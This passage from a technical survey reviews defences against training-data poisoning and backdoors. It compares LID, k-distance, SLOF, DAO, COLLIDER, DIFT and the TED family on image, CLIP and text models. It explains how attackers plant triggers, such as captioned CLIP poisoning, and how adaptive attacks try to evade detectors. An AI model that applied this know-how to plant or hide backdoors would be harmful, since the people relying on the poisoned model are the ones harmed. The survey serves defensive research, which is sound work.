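During training, the defence gives less weight to samples with high scores. When the defender knows nothing about the attack, it works best with a steep rule that cuts a sample's weight by 44% when its score is only a tenth of the way from the lowest to the highest. A second version assumes that the defender knows the score distributions of poisoned and clean samples, for example from a simulated attack.

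On house prices, the first version cut the average error by about 67% compared with an undefended model, and the second by 84% to 87%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack had raised the error by at most 25.6%. If both were right, the second version's error would be less than a fifth of that of a model trained on clean data. On simulated radio traffic, the version without knowledge of the attack made almost no difference. The error rose by 0.3% under one attack and fell by 3.5% under another.

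The gains were also small, at most 4.3%, on data from a simulated electrical grid. The attack did little damage to the grid model, so the defences had little error to remove. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 12 features limit how much the LIDs of clean and poisoned samples can differ, but the same defences cut the error by 72% to 81% on a dataset with only six features.

Weerasinghe and colleagues found that poisoned samples have high N-LID, and they give an example with a score of 2.89. By their formula, that sample's neighbours have an average LID 2.89 times its own. This is puzzling, because the argument about displaced points predicts that a poisoned sample should have a higher LID than its neighbours.

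One possible explanation is that, at high poisoning rates, poisoned points have other poisoned points close by. A single very close neighbour can be enough to lower the estimated LID sharply. For a point with four neighbours at distances 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, moving the nearest to 0.05 reduces the estimate from 22.6 to 1.3.

In *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021), Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues turned to nonlinear regression, again with raw features. Clean samples far outnumbered poisoned ones, so they could not use the LIDs of the whole training set directly, and their defence, BIG-LID, narrows the search first.

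1. Select the training samples that most influence the model's error on a separate validation set. A larger share of these are poisoned.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the logarithms of their LIDs, and list as suspects the samples that probably belong to the curve with higher LIDs.
3. Give the suspects a low weight, retrain and repeat. At the end, keep the model with the lowest validation error.

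Poisoning 10% of the data raised an undefended model's error by 7.4% on the Appliances dataset, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease data. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on Appliances and house prices when 6% of the data was poisoned. The Appliances result is modest, since the attack did little harm there even without a defense.

BIG-LID found most of its poisoned samples in the early rounds but kept flagging clean ones at a steady rate. Deleting the flagged samples increased the error, so Weerasinghe and colleagues gave them lower weights instead.

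They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the LIDs of the poisoned points low. This attack raised the error by less than 1%. A point's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so the attacker's step-by-step search kept following outdated directions. This result doesn't rule out a stronger attack that uses a different search method. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that high-confidence adversarial examples could get past Ma and colleagues' detector.

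### COLLIDER and learned representations

Researchers have computed LID from a network's activations to detect backdoors in images. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, adapted four detectors of adversarial examples to inputs containing a trigger, and found that the detectors worked better on these inputs than on adversarial examples. Their LID test used features from a network trained on clean data, which a defender may not have.

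*COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) uses the network that is being trained on the poisoned data, and tries to keep it from learning the backdoor. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, COLLIDER selects part of each class, usually 30% or 40%, and trains only on that. It begins by choosing samples with typical gradients. A sample's gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit that sample better. Early in training, poisoned samples tend to have larger and more scattered gradients than clean ones.

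This difference fades after a few epochs. From epoch 30 or 50, depending on the attack, COLLIDER therefore also favours samples with low LID. It looks for the subset *S* that minimises

Σᵢ min over *j* in *S* of [*dᵢⱼ* + λ LID(*xⱼ*)],

where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the gradients of samples *i* and *j*, and λ, set to 0.01, controls how much LID counts. The first term makes sure that every sample in the class has a selected sample with a similar gradient.

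COLLIDER computes LID from the network's final outputs, using only neighbours with the same label, and averages it over several epochs to reduce noise. It also permanently discards the samples with the highest averages.

Dolatabadi and colleagues compared ordinary training, selection by gradients alone, and the full method. They poisoned 10% of the target class in the first three rows of the table and 40% in the last two. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-12 contains larger photographs in twelve classes.

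| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, gradients only | Attack success, gradients and LID | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, gradients and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.98% | 74.9% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 100% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 92.5% | 82.1% |
| SVHN, faint stripes | 77.4% | 24.3% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
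| ImageNet-12, patch | 49.4% | 37.6% | 19.1% | 91.4% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 92.2% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 91.6% | 84.3% |

The LID term made a large difference in three of the five cases. In the other two, gradients alone had already brought the attack success rate below 8%. The effect of gradients alone on the CIFAR-10 patch attack also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over five runs.

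For that attack, Dolatabadi and colleagues tracked how much of the poison each method kept out of training. Gradient-based selection improved for a few epochs and then suddenly got worse, while adding LID from epoch 30 kept the filtering steady. The two methods removed only slightly different shares of the poison, but that difference determined whether the network learned the backdoor.

Dolatabadi and colleagues plotted LIDs for three attacks, and in each one the samples with the very highest values were all poisoned. This is evidence that LID can identify individual poisoned samples, but only some of them, because many had LIDs in the same range as clean samples. The overlap was greatest for the clean-label attack.

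COLLIDER makes up for this by discarding most of the data, and clean accuracy falls by 6 to 12 percentage points. In the same experiments, the spectral test did better against the CIFAR-10 patch, leaving an attack success rate of 1.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.1%, but it left the attack success rate at 77.3% against the stripes. COLLIDER also trains the network only once, which took 63 minutes for the patch attack, compared with 85 for the spectral test.

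### Noise, rare samples and tight clusters

An estimate from few neighbours is noisy. For data of dimension *d* and an estimate from *k* neighbours, the variance is about *d*²/(*k* − 3), a result of Levina and Bickel cited in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025). If the true dimension is 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4 with 20 neighbours and 1.0 with 100. The estimate also tends to be too high when *k* is small, as *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) shows on shapes whose dimension is known.

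This noise matters most when poison is rare. Even if the data were uniformly distributed, an estimate from 20 neighbours would by chance be more than twice the true dimension for about 0.7% of clean samples. On CIFAR-10 that is about 360 images, while a poisoning rate of 0.01% means five poisoned images.

Using more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in samples too far away to be local, which biases the estimate. COLLIDER still benefited from more neighbours. When it kept 40% of each class, the attack success rate on the CIFAR-10 patch fell from 25.6% with 20 neighbours to 6.1% with 95.

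Unusual clean samples can also have a high LID. An unaltered photograph of a cat in a costume, for example, may lie about equally far from all the other cats. Researchers have also used LID to limit the harm from accidental label errors. Filtering by LID may therefore remove unusual clean samples that the model needs. On the CIFAR-10 patch attack, selection by gradients alone gave a clean accuracy of 84.9%. Adding LID lowered it to 80.7%, although COLLIDER selected the same share of each class.

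Poisoned samples that lie close together may not have a high estimated LID. If a sample has a few poisoned neighbours very close to it and the rest are far away, its estimated LID is very low. If all *k* neighbours are poisoned, the estimate depends only on the poisoned cluster, whose shape may be no more complex than that of clean data. Backdoors make such clusters likely because the poisoned samples all share a trigger.

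Huang and colleagues found that the AUC of LID in CLIP ranged from 0.13 to 0.99, depending on the attack and the network. An AUC of 0.13 means poisoned samples usually had lower LIDs than clean ones. Flagging low LIDs would have worked well in that case but failed badly where the AUC was 0.99, and a defender who does not know the attack cannot tell whether to flag low or high values.

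## Sparse neighbourhoods around poisoned images in CLIP

The k-distance measures more directly than LID whether poisoned samples lie in sparse neighbourhoods. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images in CLIP usually have much larger k-distances than clean ones. The difference is often large enough to pick out individual poisoned images among millions.

### How an attacker poisons CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In each training step, the networks receive a batch of *N* images with their captions. If *s*ⱼₖ is the similarity between the vectors for image *j* and caption *k*, training minimises

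−(1/2*N*) Σⱼ log[exp(*s*ⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ/τ)] − (1/2*N*) Σₖ log[exp(*s*ₖₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼₖ/τ)],

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The first term is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second term is small when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a tractor" and choosing the most similar one. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to assorted training images and giving them captions that mention bananas. Training moves the triggered images towards the banana captions, so the model classifies other images with the trigger as bananas.

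CLIP's training data has captions but no class labels. The spectral tests and COLLIDER process a dataset one class at a time, so a defender must adapt them to use them here.

### Scores for sparse neighbourhoods

The simplest score is the k-distance itself. Its weakness is that some clean images also have distant neighbours, for example because they show something rare. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

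SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*),

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of the image *q*. Suppose an image has a k-distance of 12 and its neighbours all have k-distances of 8. Its SLOF is 1.5. A clean photograph of a rare subject might also have a k-distance of 12, but if its neighbours do too, its SLOF is only 1.

SLOF compares distances, although the aim is to compare densities. In five dimensions, a ball with 1.5 times the radius has 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the volume. If both balls contain *k* points, the density in the larger one is 7.6 times lower. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) makes this conversion by raising each ratio to the power of the neighbour's LID:

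DAO(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ [k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*)]^LID(*o*).

SLOF is the special case in which every LID equals 1. If all the neighbours have similar LIDs, the two scores rank images in almost the same order, and in the CLIP experiments they usually gave similar results.

### Results for two image encoders

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. Many links had expired, so they could download only 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They used two image encoders, ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) and ViT-B-16 (a transformer that processes an image as a grid of small squares). For most attacks, they looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate. Their rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%, or about 230 to 2,300 images.

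Comparing every image with 2.3 million others would be slow, so the method used random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and looked for each image's 16 nearest neighbours among the images and captions in its batch. Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four processors, not counting the time to train CLIP.

The table gives the AUC of three scores for seven of the ten attacks. The blended trigger is a faint cartoon laid over the whole image. The last row is for a targeted attack without a trigger, in which the attacker pairs one chosen image with many captions about bananas.

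| Attack | Success, ResNet-50 | k-distance | SLOF | LID | Success, ViT-B-16 | k-distance | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 99.8% | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.454 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.882 | 19.0% | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.611 | 41.4% | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.255 |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.571 | 12.2% | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.387 |
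| Blended cartoon | 75.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.549 | 95.8% | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.129 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.971 | 36.2% | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.779 |
| One chosen image | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 100% | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.790 |

On ResNet-50, k-distance and SLOF ranked almost every poisoned image above almost every clean one. The clean-label attack was the hardest to detect. Its triggered images actually match their captions about bananas, so training is less likely to move them away from ordinary pictures of bananas.

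Even these results leave many false alarms when poison is very rare. SLOF caught 95% of the patch images while flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that means flagging about 220 poisoned images and 5,700 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags are correct. The blended cartoon was poisoned at ten times that rate, and only 0.03% of clean images were flagged, so about three quarters of the flags would be correct.

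Isolation forest, an older method that does not examine neighbourhoods, did nearly as well on ResNet-50. It splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest. Its AUC for the patch was 0.997, so the poisoned images were evidently far from most of the data as well as from their own neighbours. Examining neighbourhoods helped more on ViT-B-16, where isolation forest had an AUC of 0.884 for the patch, compared with 0.985 for k-distance.

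Results on ViT-B-16 were also less even. K-distance beat SLOF by a wide margin on the blended cartoon but did worse on the attack with three triggers. SLOF may have done poorly on the cartoon because the clean images closest to the poisoned ones were unusual themselves. Their k-distances would then also be large, which would lower the ratio.

For the clean-label attack on ViT-B-16, the AUC was only about 0.7. The attack worked 19% of the time, so perhaps the network had barely learned to react to the trigger. But a weak attack can still be easy to detect, since k-distance had an AUC of 0.985 against the warping attack, which worked only 12% of the time.

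Huang and colleagues suggest a workaround for the weaker results. The defender controls training, so they can train a ResNet-50 model just to detect poisoned data, delete what it flags, and then train any other model on the rest. The extra training run took around 100 GPU hours in the paper's experiments.

They repeated the ResNet-50 tests on two other captioned-image datasets. On CC12M, which is about four times the size of CC3M, the patch was as easy to detect as before, but SLOF's AUC for the clean-label attack fell to 0.897. On RedCaps, which is made from social media posts, the AUC was 0.937 for the patch and 0.893 for the clean-label attack. The near-perfect figures therefore depend partly on the dataset.

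Chen and colleagues later compared DAO with their own detector on CC3M at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. DAO's average AUC over nine attacks was 0.929, and its lowest was 0.827, for a clean-label attack. For the blended trigger, they report an AUC of 0.845, but also that DAO could catch every poisoned pair while flagging only 3.33% of clean pairs. That would imply an AUC of at least 0.967, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

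### What filtering removes and what remains

Huang and colleagues tested DAO scores as a defence by deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retraining the ResNet-50 model from scratch.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.5% |
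| Blended cartoon | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Faint stripes | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One chosen image | 100% | 0.0% |

Deleting 10% discards about 230,000 pairs, of which at most 230 were poisoned in the patch attack. Deleting 1% was enough for that attack. A defender who does not know the attack has no obvious way to choose the percentage, which is why the researchers tested a high one.

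The two failures are not easy to predict from the detection results. DAO had a higher AUC against the colour filter than against the clean-label patch, yet of these two triggers, only the colour filter still worked after the data was filtered. Triggers may differ in how many poisoned images must survive filtering for them to work.

The training method also matters. Retraining on the same filtered data but adding a second objective that uses only images reduced the success rate to 0.3% for the colour filter and 0.2% for the three triggers with several targets, even though the same leftover poison was present.

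Filtering only slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, from between 16.2% and 17.1% to between 15.8% and 16.7%. These are weak models, however, and filtering may reduce a stronger model's accuracy more. In tests by Chen and colleagues, filtering with DAO lowered accuracy from about 59% to 56%. It also reduced the average attack success rate from 80% to 3.7%, but three of the nine attacks still worked about 9% to 12% of the time.

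Huang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the detector and controls the training, which is more power than a data poisoner has. They added the poisoned images' SLOF scores to the training loss so that the model would learn to hide them, but the AUC rose from 0.999 to 1.000. They argue that an image can look normal in one batch and still stand out in others, and that no attacker could prepare for every possible batch. But because this attack failed to hide the poisoned images, the result is little evidence of what a better attack could do.

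### An unplanned backdoor made of birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Many were placeholders with a notice that the image was no longer available. The original photographs had disappeared from the web, but their captions remained in the dataset. Removing such pairs does no harm, which helps explain why filtering reduced accuracy so little.

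They also found 798 nearly identical pictures of birthday cakes, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share that a patch attack needs. They suspected that the repeated picture had accidentally become a trigger.

To check this, they searched for a small pattern that would move the representations of ordinary photographs towards the cake caption. The search started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted both the pattern and the area it covered. The study's web page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, explains that they added the caption as an extra option because ImageNet has no class for such cakes. When they added the pattern to ImageNet photographs, their own CLIP model matched them to the cake caption 92% of the time.

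A pattern recovered in the same way worked 99% of the time on a model trained on CC12M and released by OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open-source versions of CLIP. Other people could therefore already download and build on a model that contained the accidental trigger.

As a control, they ran the search twice with a caption about a great white shark. The resulting patterns worked 45% and 13% of the time. This makes it less likely that the method can find a strong trigger for any caption, but the comparison is uneven because the cake search began with a real picture of a cake, while the shark searches began with random noise. Also, if someone adds a cake to a photograph, a model that then chooses a cake caption is not obviously making a mistake.

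The outlier detector was able to find a picture with 797 near-copies because a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains, on average, only 0.7 of them. Many of the cakes therefore had no other cake in their batch. If the detector had compared each cake with the whole dataset, its 16 nearest neighbours would almost certainly have been other cakes, and its k-distance would have been tiny.

### The effect of batch size, poisoning rate and *k*

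The same arithmetic applies to deliberately poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch, and all its neighbours are clean and far away. At 5%, the batch contains about 100 poisoned images, and all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image may be poisoned too.

The number of neighbours therefore has to be judged against the batch size. Sixteen images are 0.8% of a batch of 2,048. If the detector searched all 2.3 million images, it would need roughly the 18,000th neighbour to cover the same distance. These neighbourhoods are only loosely local, and they can reach beyond a small group of poisoned images because they are so large.

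Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for the patch trigger. The table shows the AUC of each score and the average number of poisoned images per batch.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | *k* | LID | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
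| 5% | 102 | 16 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned images have higher LIDs than clean ones, but from 1% upwards they have lower LIDs. A poisoned image is usually alone in its batch at the lowest rate, but at higher rates it has other poisoned images nearby, which lower its LID estimate.

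This also explains some of LID's odd results at a fixed poisoning rate. In the attack that reuses one chosen image, the copies are identical, so a second copy in the batch should reduce the estimated LID to almost zero. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a copy has about an 82% chance of being alone in its batch. If LID succeeds when the copy is alone and fails otherwise, its AUC should be about 0.82, and the measured values were 0.806 and 0.790. At 0.1%, the chance of being alone is 13%, which matches the AUC of 0.129 for the blended cartoon on ViT-B-16, where the cartoon may have given the poisoned images nearly identical representations.

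K-distance does not reverse in this way. The k-distances of poisoned images shrank as more poison entered the batch, but even at 5% they were larger than those of clean images. At that rate, a poisoned image shares its batch with about 100 other poisoned images, yet its 16th-nearest neighbour is still farther away than a clean image's. The triggered images must therefore be more widely spaced than clean images are in their own neighbourhoods, even if they all lie in one region.

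SLOF and DAO fail at 10% for a different reason. If all of a poisoned image's neighbours are also poisoned, they have large k-distances too, so the ratios are close to 1, as they are for ordinary clean images. Raising *k* to 256 fixes this because the batch contains only about 205 poisoned images, so each neighbourhood must include clean images, whose k-distances are smaller. It is less clear why the ratios still worked at 5% with *k* = 16, when the neighbours could all have been poisoned.

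A larger *k* is therefore safer against heavy poisoning. At the original, lower poisoning rates, k-distance, SLOF and DAO gave similar results for every *k* from 16 to 256. Huang and colleagues still prefer 16 because they think anyone is unlikely to poison 5% of a web-scale dataset. They cite an estimate that poisoning even 0.1% by buying expired domains would cost about 10,000 US dollars.

### Detectors that look for dense clusters

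Some researchers have found the opposite signature in models that learn from images without captions or labels. Like CLIP, these models use contrastive learning, but compare images with images. SimCLR, for example, makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image and trains the network to give them similar representations that differ from those of other images. An attacker can add a faint regular pattern to images of one class so that the network learns to associate the pattern with that class.

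*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) measured the average distance between triggered images in a SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 0 is the smallest average distance measured and 1 is the largest, the triggered images scored 0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56.

These tight clusters were not clearly separate from the clean data. In one model trained on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were triggered images, roughly as many as came from the target class itself. Activation clustering did not even identify the poisoned class in the SimCLR model for CIFAR-10, because its silhouette scores ranked that class below some clean ones.

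Li and colleagues then searched for dense clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points into a cluster when enough of them lie within a fixed distance of each other. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a minimum of 30 points, DBSCAN caught 96.6% of the poisoned images but also flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. Raising the minimum to 100 points reduced the false positives to 0.4% and the share of poisoned images caught to 80.1%. That left about 100 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked 44% of the time after retraining. A slower algorithm, OPTICS, caught 99.6% of the poisoned images with no false positives.

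Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), look for the same dense clusters while the model is still training.

1. After each pass through the data, compute the k-distance of every training image and select those with the smallest values.
2. Compare each selected image with ten clean reference images per class. Keep it as a suspect only if it is far from every class, because a clean image should be close to at least one.
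3. Repeat after later passes, keeping only the images selected each time, until the list stops changing.
4. Add other images whose representations are similar to those of the suspects.
5. Train the network briefly to push the suspects apart, and then continue ordinary training without them.

The DIFT defence was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), with 1% of each dataset poisoned and three contrastive learning methods used on each. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 49% and 99%. With DIFT, it was at most 5.3%. Accuracy fell by up to 2 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets and by about 3 to 4 points on ImageNet-100.

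Detection alone did not remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, leaving out the step that pushes the suspected images apart raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 86.4%. The network had already learned the backdoor by the time DIFT identified the poisoned images, and further training on clean images did not erase it.

Zhu and colleagues also argue mathematically that poisoned images should cluster. But their result about triggered images assumes that adding the trigger brings representations closer together, which is most of what the result is meant to explain, so the evidence for dense clusters is experimental.

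### Why the two signatures differ

Part of the difference comes from the number of poisoned images each detector processes at once. DIFT searches the whole training set, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so a poisoned image can have hundreds of poisoned neighbours. In the CLIP experiments at a 0.01% poisoning rate, a poisoned image usually has none, so its k-distance measures the gap to the clean data rather than the spacing inside a poisoned cluster.

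The number of poisoned images in a batch does not fully explain the sparse neighbourhoods, because CLIP's poisoned images still had large k-distances when 100 of them shared a batch. The two kinds of model must also arrange poisoned images differently. In the SimCLR attacks, all the triggered images come from one class, so they resemble each other even without the trigger, whereas in most CLIP attacks the attacker adds the trigger to assorted web photographs. If CLIP's representations keep some of that variety, the poisoned images will be more spread out. The clean-label attack on CLIP fits this explanation, since its triggered images all have captions about bananas and its sparse neighbourhoods were the hardest to detect.

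A defender who looks for the wrong signature can delete only clean images and so raise the poisoned share of the remaining data. This would happen if the defender deleted the images with the smallest k-distances in the CLIP experiment with 5% poison, or those with the largest k-distances in a SimCLR model with a tight poisoned cluster.

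## Following a sample's nearest neighbours from layer to layer

Most of the neighbourhood scores so far use representations from a single layer, usually at or near the end of the network, where triggered images may already have merged with clean ones. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, traced this merging. At each layer, they averaged the activations of clean images from the target class and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the activations of other images. In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class approached the average first, and triggered images followed only once the trigger took effect, so the two groups differed most in the layers between. In one traffic-sign classifier with a patch trigger, the groups were similar again by the last layer before classification,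 which is the layer most detectors use.

The detector adds up the similarities at three layers near the widest gap. Against six attacks on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, it caught nearly every triggered image and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Activation clustering on the last hidden layer caught 25% of triggered images on average.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed topological evolution dynamics (TED) in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. TED follows an input's neighbours through many layers of the model. An older method, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), used the labels of the training samples nearest to an input at every layer to judge how far to trust the model's prediction.

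### How TED scores an input

TED screens inputs to an already trained model. The defender needs the activations at each layer and a clean reference set, which contained 20 images per class in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

1. Run the reference images through the model and store their activations at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the model and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort the reference images by their distance to the input, and record the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class.
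4. Treat the list of ranks as the input's trajectory.
5. Flag the input if its trajectory is unusual compared with those of the reference images.

Finally, TED uses principal component analysis to find the patterns in how clean trajectories normally vary. It gives a high score to any trajectory that does not fit these patterns.

Suppose a backdoored model labels aeroplanes as birds when they carry a trigger. In this invented example, the network has four layers, and the reference set contains three birds, three aeroplanes and three cats. The table lists the five reference images nearest to a real bird and to a triggered aeroplane, both of which the model labels "bird".

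| Layer | Neighbours of the real bird, nearest first | Rank | Neighbours of the triggered aeroplane, nearest first | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aeroplane, bird, cat, bird, aeroplane | 2 | aeroplane, cat, aeroplane, bird, cat | 4 |
| 2 | bird, bird, aeroplane, cat, bird | 1 | aeroplane, aeroplane, aeroplane, cat, bird | 5 |
| 3 | bird, bird, bird, cat, aeroplane | 1 | aeroplane, aeroplane, bird, aeroplane, bird | 3 |
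| 4 | bird, bird, bird, aeroplane, cat | 1 | bird, bird, bird, aeroplane, cat | 1 |

The real bird's trajectory is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the triggered aeroplane's is (4, 5, 3, 1). Their neighbours are the same at the last layer but differ in the earlier layers, where the triggered aeroplane still lies among other aeroplanes.

Ranks put all the layers on one scale. Layers have different numbers of activations, so a distance of 10 may be large at one layer and small at another, but a rank of 5 out of 9 is comparable at both.

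Mo and colleagues call the method topological because it depends on the order of an input's neighbours rather than their distances from it. Doubling every distance at a layer leaves the neighbours' ranks unchanged. But the term is loose, because stretching the layer in one direction can change the ranks, while strictly topological properties survive any continuous stretching. Unlike persistent homology, TED also doesn't identify loops or holes.

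### What TED caught

Mo and colleagues built a difficult attack to test TED. Its trigger differs from image to image and works only on images from one class, and the attacker controls the whole training process. The researchers compared TED with several other detectors, including SCAn and Beatrix, which analyse the statistics of representations near the end of the network. They tuned each detector to flag about 5% of clean images.

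| Dataset | Triggered images caught: TED | Beatrix | SCAn | Harmless triggered images flagged: TED | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 82.5% | 44.0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.9% | 62.6% |

The harmless images carry a trigger but come from classes on which it has no effect. The paper counts flags on these images as false positives, although many defenders would want to know that someone had added a trigger.

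TED had less of an advantage against attacks designed by other researchers. When the trigger varied between images but worked on images from every class, TED caught 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and Beatrix caught 99.0%. Against a fixed trigger that worked only on images from one class, TED had to flag 2.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images to catch 99% of the triggered ones, while SCAn had to flag only 0.48%.

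With 200 reference images per class, TED's AUC was 0.997 on 100 classes of ImageNet and 0.930 on photographs of 83 people's faces. It did worse on text. In models that classify tweets as toxic or harmless, it caught 92% to 95% of triggered tweets but flagged about 20% of clean ones.

TED sets its threshold from clean trajectories, so at the usual setting it flags about 5% of clean inputs even if the model has no backdoor. A stricter threshold of four standard deviations reduced this to 0.7% on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model and still caught 92.4% of triggered inputs to a backdoored model.

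TED may not need every layer of the network. When Mo and colleagues used random subsets of the layers, down to a quarter of them, detection accuracy mostly stayed above 90%. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every input would also leave the outlier detector's scores unchanged. TED's advantage may therefore come from including a few layers where the trigger is visible, as Jebreel and colleagues' detector does, rather than from the order in which the ranks change.

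### A separate standard for each class

An attacker can try to make triggered inputs follow more ordinary trajectories, for example by weakening the link the model learns between the trigger and the target class. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *TED-LaST* that TED is vulnerable to such attacks because it learns what is normal from all classes together. If clean cat images change rank more than clean bird images, a triggered image labelled "bird" can change rank as much as a cat image and still go undetected.

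They measured this movement by adding up the changes in rank from one layer to the next. In the invented example, the total is 1 for the real bird and 5 for the triggered aeroplane. In six attack settings on CIFAR-10, triggered images tended to have higher totals than clean images of the target class, even when TED's overall comparison no longer separated the two well.

TED-LaST therefore trains a separate outlier detector for each class. It also multiplies each rank by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher for layers that separate the class more clearly from the others. To set the weights, the defender links each reference image to its nearest neighbours at a layer and calculates how much more often than chance the links join two images from the class or two images from outside it.

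The paper reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, and F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. Together, these determine the true positive rates below for two attacks that weaken separation, in tests with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images.

| Dataset | Trigger | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blended image | 57% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patches | 70% | 91% |
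| GTSRB | Blended image | 96% | 97% |
| GTSRB | Small patches | 45% | over 99% |

For the blended image on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.981. Most of the improvement seems to come from using a separate detector for each class. Adding clean images from other classes to a detector lowered its AUC, and the first extra class lowered it the most. The layer weights raised the AUC by no more than about 0.005.

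These experiments used 200 clean images per class. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,000 images, ten times as many as in the original CIFAR-10 tests of TED. A defender with a small reference set may be unable to learn what is normal for each class separately.

### Triggered inputs that drift away and return

In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the method work with far fewer clean images. They argue that TED's main weakness is that it discards distances. An input labelled "bird" gets the best rank if its nearest neighbour is a reference image of a bird, even when that image is very far away.

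They looked for such cases by plotting activations from four layers of a ResNet-18 with a CIFAR-10 backdoor. Clean images of a class lay close to a thin, curved surface in the much larger space of possible activations. Triggered images started near this surface but drifted off it. At a later layer, most lay well outside the clean region but still had the best possible rank. By the last of the four layers, they had rejoined the clean images. The plots illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, because they show only one attack and flattening activations to two dimensions can distort distances.

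TED++ keeps the ranks but adds a distance check. It surrounds each class's surface with a tube at every layer. An input outside the tube gets the worst possible rank, equal to the number of reference images, instead of its ordinary rank.

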